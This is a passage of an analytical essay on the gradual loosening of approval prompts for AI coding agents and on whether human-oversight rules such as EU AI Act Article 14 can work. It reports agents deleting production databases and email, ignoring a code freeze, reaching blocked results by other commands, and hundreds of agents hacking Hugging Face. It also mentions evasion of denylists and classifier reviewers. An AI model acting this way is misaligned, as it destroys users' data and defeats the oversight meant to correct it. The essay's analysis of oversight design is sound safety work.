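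Experience also makes the next step easier, because people worry less about errors in a system they have tried. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, came to run under the automatic reviewer, and that this gave them more confidence in releasing it widely. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it also made the mode cheaper for most individual and team users by no longer charging them for the extra text that the classifier processes.

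A compromise can also be unstable because some people like it less than either extreme. An agent that asks for approval three times an hour gives the developer little control but still keeps them at the desk. Someone who would happily supervise every step of a delicate repair, or leave a routine one to run overnight, may like this arrangement least. Anthropic and OpenAI both complained that prompts kept people from leaving an agent to work on a long task. Partial approval also takes upkeep. Garner Health, which made auto mode its default, no longer has to maintain lists of allowed commands by hand.

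### Changed attitudes and small changes

Some of Volokh's other mechanisms work by changing people's minds. People tend to assume that an existing rule is probably a good one, especially on technical questions, where they defer to experts. A default setting may have the same effect. Few developers can judge whether a classifier misses too much, so they may take the maker's choice of default as a sign that it doesn't.

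People also tend to prefer the middle option. Volokh describes an experiment in which half of the participants thought a mid-range camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When a second group could also choose an expensive model, they preferred the mid-range camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

Codex's menu changed in a way that could produce this effect. At launch, its loosest level let the agent edit files and run commands in the project without asking. Later, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* announced a simpler menu that put nearly the same permission in the middle, between read-only and full access. Anthropic likewise introduced auto mode as a "middle path" between approving everything and skipping all checks. That description is accurate only because the menu also includes a dangerous option. Nobody has tested whether these menus changed what developers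 chose.

A trial can also mislead people if its benefits are easier to see than its harms. Anthropic could count the additional pull requests that users of auto mode completed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Martin Emde, an engineer at Gusto, used auto mode every day and started 2,425 Claude Code sessions within months. His team took the classifier's refusals as evidence that it was working, but the refusals gave them no information about the harmful actions it allowed. Volokh also warns about trials whose supporters evaluate them, and here the makers supplied most of the numbers.

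People can also accept small changes without being persuaded of them, because they may give each one little thought. Users save allow rules one at a time, usually during other work. Cursor retired its strictest mode and recommended model review a week later, and neither change would have seemed worth opposing to most users. Volokh adds that journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series, so later steps may get less scrutiny even when they matter more.

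### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organization can come to accept a danger it once took seriously. Hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets of NASA's space shuttle. The shuttle kept coming back safely, so NASA waived its own requirements for the seals and kept flying. Vaughan told Retro Report, for *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". In January 1986, engineers advised against launching Challenger below 53°F. NASA launched at 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

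Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules but found that NASA consistently followed its own procedures, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warning signs did not stop NASA. Flights with little or no damage followed damaged ones, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some incidents as too unusual to happen again. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Schedules and budgets discouraged a longer investigation, and the officials who reviewed each launch depended on the project teams for their information.

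The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees the same pattern in AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. That inference is especially weak because an attacker may not have tried yet.

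A clean record is weak evidence about accidents too. The space shuttle flew 24 times without a failure before the Challenger disaster. If every launch had carried a 12% chance of disaster, 24 straight successes would still have happened about one time in twenty. By the same calculation, a developer who has run 1,000 agent sessions without a serious loss can't rule out a risk of 3 in 1,000 per session. At five sessions a day for 250 working days, that risk would mean almost four serious losses a year.

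Among the products, Visual Studio Code comes closest to this pattern. In September 2025, Microsoft added a frightening warning to the setting that approves everything. Less than six months later, users could turn that setting on by typing `/yolo`. GitHub (2026) then described the new Autopilot level as one where agents "approve their own actions", although no person is approving them. The sequence looks like normalization, but neither company said that a few months without incidents had persuaded it to loosen approval.

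NASA was departing from an engineering requirement, whereas per-action approval was a cautious starting point that nobody had shown to work. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon's security division applies Vaughan's idea to the approvals. His example is a new nurse who responds to every alarm at first but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He expects people who approve agents' actions to go from good work to poor work "pretty quickly" as well. If he is right, the deviation that became normal was approving without reading, and a maker that removes the prompt is only giving up a check that had already failed.

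### Pressure from competitors

Brandwine is also unusually direct about another cause, competitive pressure. He says Amazon is weighing the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". If one company drops its approval prompts, a competitor that keeps them may lose impatient customers, even if both would rather move slowly. This pressure can reach a company through user requests, such as the user's request that Google give Antigravity an equivalent of Claude Code's most dangerous option.

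Microsoft's Autopilot, Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's automatic reviewer and Cursor's version all appeared between March 9 and May 29, 2026. The close timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The four makers may have copied one another, or they may all have been waiting for models good enough to do the reviewing.

Makers also compete on safety. In August, Anthropic published results in which hostile instructions succeeded against Codex but not against Claude Code. Customers who read such comparisons give makers a reason to improve their reviewers, but much less reason to bring back approval prompts, since fewer interruptions are a selling point for each company.

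### The case that circumstances changed

This history may have a less worrying explanation. Models got better, sandboxes limited the damage agents could do, and people learned which approval prompts were useless. A sensible person would then have loosened the settings even if no earlier loosening had made it easier.

There is good evidence for each part. As Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, Anthropic's employees needed to intervene less often. In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks almost never succeeded against recent Claude models, even with the checks switched off. Codex can let an agent run most commands without asking because the sandbox contains them. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions, as one would expect if they had learned where their attention was useful. The developer rob137 (2026) gives the user's view in the blog post *Today's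 Bite Point*, writing that the calculation changes "when the risky thing stops failing". rob137 knows people who now review whole pull requests where they once checked each smaller change.

The order of events also counts against a simple slippery slope explanation. Auto-GPT had a mode without approval in the spring of 2023, before the allowlists and model reviewers that supposedly led to such modes. Instead, the gradual changes were in the default setting and in the number of people willing to choose a looser one.

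Auto mode tightened control for people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, so not every change loosened it.

The phrase "stops failing" is the weak point in this explanation, because a person who no longer reads the prompts also stops noticing failures. A month with no noticed failures can mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is looking. People also give better models more work and more access, which can offset a lower risk per action. Grigorev's, Crane's and Yue's accidents all happened in 2026, with agents much better than those of 2023.

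### Timing, defaults and reversals

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If each step made the next likelier | If circumstances improved |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| **Timing** | settings loosen after looser habits spread | settings loosen after a better model or a new safeguard arrives |
| **Defaults** | they keep loosening, even where mistakes are costly | they loosen where mistakes are contained or reversible |
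| **Reversals** | rare, prompted by public harm, and often temporary | common when evidence shows that a step went too far |

The timing of the early options fits the slope, or simple user demand, better than the other account. Auto-GPT's continuous mode, Cursor's Yolo Mode and Microsoft's experimental setting all removed approval without adding anything to contain the agent, although Cursor's agent had just become better at correcting its own errors. The arrival of the sandbox doesn't explain why OpenAI loosened the Codex default when it did in 2025, because the Mac version had run commands in a sandbox since launch. The model reviewers of 2026 fit the other account better, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each introduced a new check along with the new freedom. Anthropic's August decision fits both accounts, because it followed months of testing and Anthropic justified it partly by how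 many people had already stopped reviewing.

Default settings mostly support the view that circumstances changed. None of Claude Code, Codex or Cursor starts a new session on the user's own computer in a fully permissive mode. OpenAI recommends looser permissions for folders under version control and read-only access for folders without it. Even with its automatic reviewer on, Codex still sends requests to control a desktop application to the user, and OpenAI's browser agents have kept asking before payments across several model generations.

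These limits may not last. Auto mode once blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch and now generally allows them. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually have the same permissions as employees, and suggest that this "far future" might begin as soon as late 2026. Volokh argues that it is reasonable to be more wary of a modest step when the people proposing it openly want a larger one. OpenAI was at least candid about its goal, which it says depends on agents becoming much more robust.

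Reversals have interrupted this erosion, but few of them restored approval of each action. Cursor removed its denylist after outsiders showed how to evade it. Railway began delaying deletions after Crane's accident. Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week, including one that lasted six hours. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company then required more reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI. Internal documents linked a series of incidents to such changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page.

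Some of the new limits make it easier to remove some approval prompts while keeping others. Volokh notes that people may reject a useful first step because they fear the second, and that a firm barrier against the second can persuade them to accept the first. A company might refuse to let its programmers use Copilot's agents if anyone could switch off the prompts. In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a way for administrators to prevent programmers from doing so. An administrator can then exempt file edits from approval without worrying that a tired employee will exempt everything else.

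Reversals that restrict access but leave the prompts off fit both explanations. Makers would choose them if prompts had proved ineffective or if users had become too used to working without prompts to accept them again. How long a reversal has lasted also matters, because Vaughan found that budget decisions and the pressures of daily work can undo safety reforms years after an accident. A more informative case would be a maker that tightened a default because of its own evidence, before an accident forced it to, and then kept it tight. Microsoft came closest in September 2025, when it made users who had turned off approval choose again, but the `/yolo` command followed in March.

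## Whether human in the loop can serve as a rule

A government or an employer might stop the gradual loosening of approval with a fixed rule that a person must approve an agent's actions, regardless of how few accidents there had been or what settings competitors offered. But a developer who clicks yes 100 times a day without reading would satisfy that rule, so its effectiveness depends on how it defines oversight.

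### What oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if the person has:

- causal power, meaning they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation, including which action would prevent the harm
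- self-control, meaning they can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention
- fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk

A developer answering command prompts has real causal power, because the program won't run a command without approval. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button. Lemkin's code freeze on Replit and Yue's attempts to stop OpenClaw from her phone while it deleted her email were pseudo-options, because both were only messages to the model. Refusing a prompt does block the command, although the agent may then reach the same result with a different one.

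Epistemic access requires enough knowledge for the purpose, though not perfect knowledge, and it varies from one prompt to the next. A developer who knows the project can probably judge `git push`, but can't judge `python3 setup.py` without opening the script. Grigorev understood what `terraform destroy` does but didn't know that the state file described his live platform.

To illustrate self-control, Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They count this oversight as ineffective, however willing the person is. By that standard, a long run of harmless prompts is a flaw in the approval process, and telling developers to concentrate won't fix it. The paid testers who approved a planted dangerous command after 50 or more prompts may have lost focus in this way.

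Developers want to avoid losing data, but they also want the agent to finish, and the person checking a command is usually the one waiting for its result. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who has to find the best candidates and also check the selection software for unfairness. Making people justify their decisions might help, but it can backfire if they only have to explain overriding the system. Approval prompts have a mild form of this problem, because approving a command takes one keypress but rejecting it usefully means typing a sentence about what to do instead.

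*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions and suggests that designers can encourage good intentions by making the work motivating. That is hard to do when the work is answering repeated approval prompts for routine commands such as `npm test`.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of human oversight as a matter of degree that depends on context, so the same developer can oversee one action well and the next one badly. A promise of "human oversight" therefore means little unless it specifies which actions the person checks and what they can see when they do.

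### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
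- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a given system may not need all of it. No item requires a person to approve each action. An agent that ran without approval prompts might comply if it had a clear display and a working stop button. But the fourth item may require more, because nobody can override or reverse the deletion of a database that had no backup. An agent that could delete such a database would arguably need a check beforehand.

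The item on automation bias comes closest to approval fatigue. Sterz and colleagues find it out of place because it names one bias and leaves out others, along with exhaustion and lack of motivation. Making people aware of the bias may not achieve much either. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. A company could warn its staff about the bias, as the law requires, and they could still approve everything.

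Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028, to those built into regulated products. The EU delayed them partly to have technical standards ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Sterz and colleagues warned in 2024 that work on the standards was at an early stage and that Article 14 was too vague to apply without them.

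Most coding agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses, but not writing software. An agent that repairs an invoice test is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk, but the same agent could come under the rules if a company used it to rank job applicants.

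### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require, because they follow bad advice from the software and override good advice. The policies make matters worse by falsely reassuring the public and letting agencies adopt faulty systems.

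One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it still raises the concerns about error and bias that the judge's discretion was supposed to settle. By relying on that discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the software was good enough to use.

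Approval prompts can let the maker of a coding agent advertise how much the agent does alone, while answering questions about danger by pointing to the person who approves its actions. After the Kiro outage, Amazon's spokesperson said that the agent asks for authorization by default. A company that believes this defense has less reason to build a sandbox or narrow the agent's access, either of which would also protect users who don't read the prompts.

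Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions to Green's argument, because they publicly called approval prompts unreliable and gave that as a reason to build alternatives. The argument applies most strongly to a company that still treats the prompt as its main safeguard.

Under some of the guidance Green reviewed, a decision counts as solely automated if officials agree with the algorithm too often, since this suggests rubber-stamping. Claude Code's 97% approval rate would count against it on this test. Green objects that an algorithm that needs frequent overriding should be improved or dropped. For coding agents, the test is also flawed because a developer could pass it by refusing harmless commands.

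Green would still have algorithms supervised, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it, and submit both to public review. The evidence would come from experiments with laypeople and then with the officials who would oversee the algorithm, followed by monitoring once it was in use. A company could likewise test its own developers with planted commands before counting their approval as a safeguard.

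The comparison with government has limits. The officials Green discusses mostly make decisions about other people, whereas a developer is often harmed by their own agent's bad command and so has more reason to catch it. But the developer may know less about the task than an official knows about theirs. People use agents for work they find slow or difficult, and Green notes that checking an automated system can be harder than doing the original job.

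### Who answers for an unread approval

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology instead of the human.

Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

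Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But their instruments had misled them, and the focus on their mistakes drew attention away from the control room's designers and the managers who had tolerated a faulty pipe for weeks. A developer is in much the same position when an approval prompt shows `terraform destroy` without naming the databases it will delete. The log will show that the developer approved the command, but it may not show that the prompt left out the databases.

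Sterz and colleagues propose that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These conditions help divide the blame. Suppose a developer approves a command without reading it, and the command plainly deletes a whole drive. The information was on the screen, so ignorance is a poor excuse. If the command was `python3 setup.py` and the harm lay inside the script, reading the prompt would not have helped, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever designed the prompt. If the drive command was the 300th prompt of the day, the developer's self-control is also in doubt, and an employer who expected that pace shares the blame.

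In a permissive mode nobody approves the harmful action, so the question is whether whoever removed the approval prompt is responsible. Someone who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` on a laptop with production credentials has ignored the warning in the option's name. But users who never changed a permissive default have hardly made a choice, and the maker who set it knows far more than they do about how often its classifier fails. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same outcome, which suits these cases better than looking for one culprit.

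Contracts divide responsibility more simply. Farrag and Saber found that the providers' terms leave the user responsible for an agent's output. Microsoft accepts responsibility for delivering "secure, compliant, and trustworthy" AI infrastructure and services, and separately binds its business customers to a code of conduct. A secure service will still run a command that its user approved by mistake, so under this division the customer is probably responsible for the mistake. Courts may decide otherwise, and Sterz and colleagues caution against using their account of moral responsibility as a guide to the law.

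Being held responsible doesn't make people feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash. If approval prompts have a similar effect, a company may have a named person for every action, but few of those people may think the decision was theirs.

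### The case for keeping approval

None of this shows that people are useless as a check. Green cites an evaluation that found staff using a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before working out what would make it effective.

One promising design is for tasks in which a machine sorts items into categories. The machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set, which on certain tasks produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from every category. Auto mode is weakest when a request is ambiguous, so a coding agent could likewise ask the user "Which of these two branches should I delete?" in those cases and otherwise keep working.

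Green also reports that people can make better use of an algorithm if they commit to a preliminary judgment before seeing its suggestion. Asking for one before every command would be far too slow, but it would be reasonable before a major deletion. The program could ask the developer to type what they expect to lose, then show what the command would delete. Grigorev would have typed that he expected to lose duplicates, then seen his production database on the list.

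The evidence from coding agents is only suggestive. The paid testers were more likely to refuse the planted command early in a session, but most approved it even then. Showing fewer prompts therefore won't be enough unless each prompt also makes the consequences clear.

Being able to stop an agent is useful even if people seldom do it, because it takes no time or effort while the agent works properly. Suppose one session in 1,000 would cause damage that takes 500 hours to repair. A stop button that always worked in time would save an average of half an hour per session, even though people would use it only once in 1,000 sessions.

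Stopping often comes too late, as it would have for PocketOS. Stopping can also do harm. The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by intervening, and an agent that halts midway through converting a database may leave it unusable. Article 14's requirement that a system halt "in a safe state" is therefore harder to meet than it sounds.

### What companies have promised

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist Code of Conduct for its in-house AI models. Its overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, communicate in ways people can understand, and treat any violation of the code as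 a failure. The last rule addresses the worry that an AI system will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face "a warning shot".

Microsoft does not yet use the code in training. It invited public comments for six weeks and planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide the models it develops from 2027.

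As reported, these promises cover correction and stopping, and they don't require anyone to approve an action in advance. A model could follow them all while running in Autopilot, the mode in Microsoft's code editor that skips confirmation dialogs. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says the company wants AI "within limits" and not an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy, but that doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, while Microsoft's editor runs agents from other companies too.

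A code of conduct used in training, like an instruction in a project file, can't guarantee what a model does. Anthropic gives *Claude's constitution* (2026) a central part in training Claude, but warns in it that the model's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A model's commitment to accept shutdown is most useful alongside a stop control that works even if the model doesn't cooperate.

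### Four kinds of rule

Requiring a person to approve every action is one way to mandate oversight. A rule could instead require approval for each task as a whole or only for irreversible actions, or require that a person be able to stop the agent.

| Rule | How to check it | What makes it hard to keep |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A person approves each action | logs show who said yes, but not whether they read the prompt | the number of prompts leads people to skim or add exemptions |
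| A person approves each plan or finished change | the server that hosts the code can block a merge without a review | agents produce changes faster than people can read them |
| A person approves each irreversible action | try the listed actions in a test account and see whether they wait | someone has to maintain the list, and the agent may find a route that isn't on it |
| A person can stop the agent at any time | give the stop command during a test and time the result | the command has to reach background agents and work from wherever the person is |

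The rule about stopping is the easiest to check, because a test gives a clear result and nobody has to guess what a person was thinking. OpenClaw would have failed a test run from Yue's phone. The rule is also the easiest to keep, since it doesn't slow the work and nobody gains much by switching it off, but it does the least to prevent quick, permanent damage.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions would close much of that gap with few approvals. In Anthropic's sample of calls from its public interface, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would need approval for eight of them. Identifying those eight is harder. If a detector caught 90% of the irreversible calls and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the person would see about 27 prompts a day, 20 of them unnecessary. A person could still read that many, but the detector would miss an average of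 four irreversible calls every five days.

The detector matters less if the service that holds the data enforces the rule. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, whichever agent sends the request and whatever mode the agent is in. A company can test the delay by deleting something unimportant. Such a rule is also harder to weaken by arguing that each new permission is only slightly riskier than the last, because people can agree more easily on whether a deletion is permanent than on whether a risk is small.

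Rules that require review of plans and finished changes are better at catching a bad approach than rules that require approval of each action, but it is just as hard to check whether the reviewer read the change as whether someone read an approval prompt.

Approving every action is the strictest rule in theory and the hardest to keep. It still suits short jobs where any step could do serious damage and the person understands every step. Grigorev imposed even stricter control on his infrastructure after losing his database, but he would probably give up within a week if he had to do the same for every edit and test.
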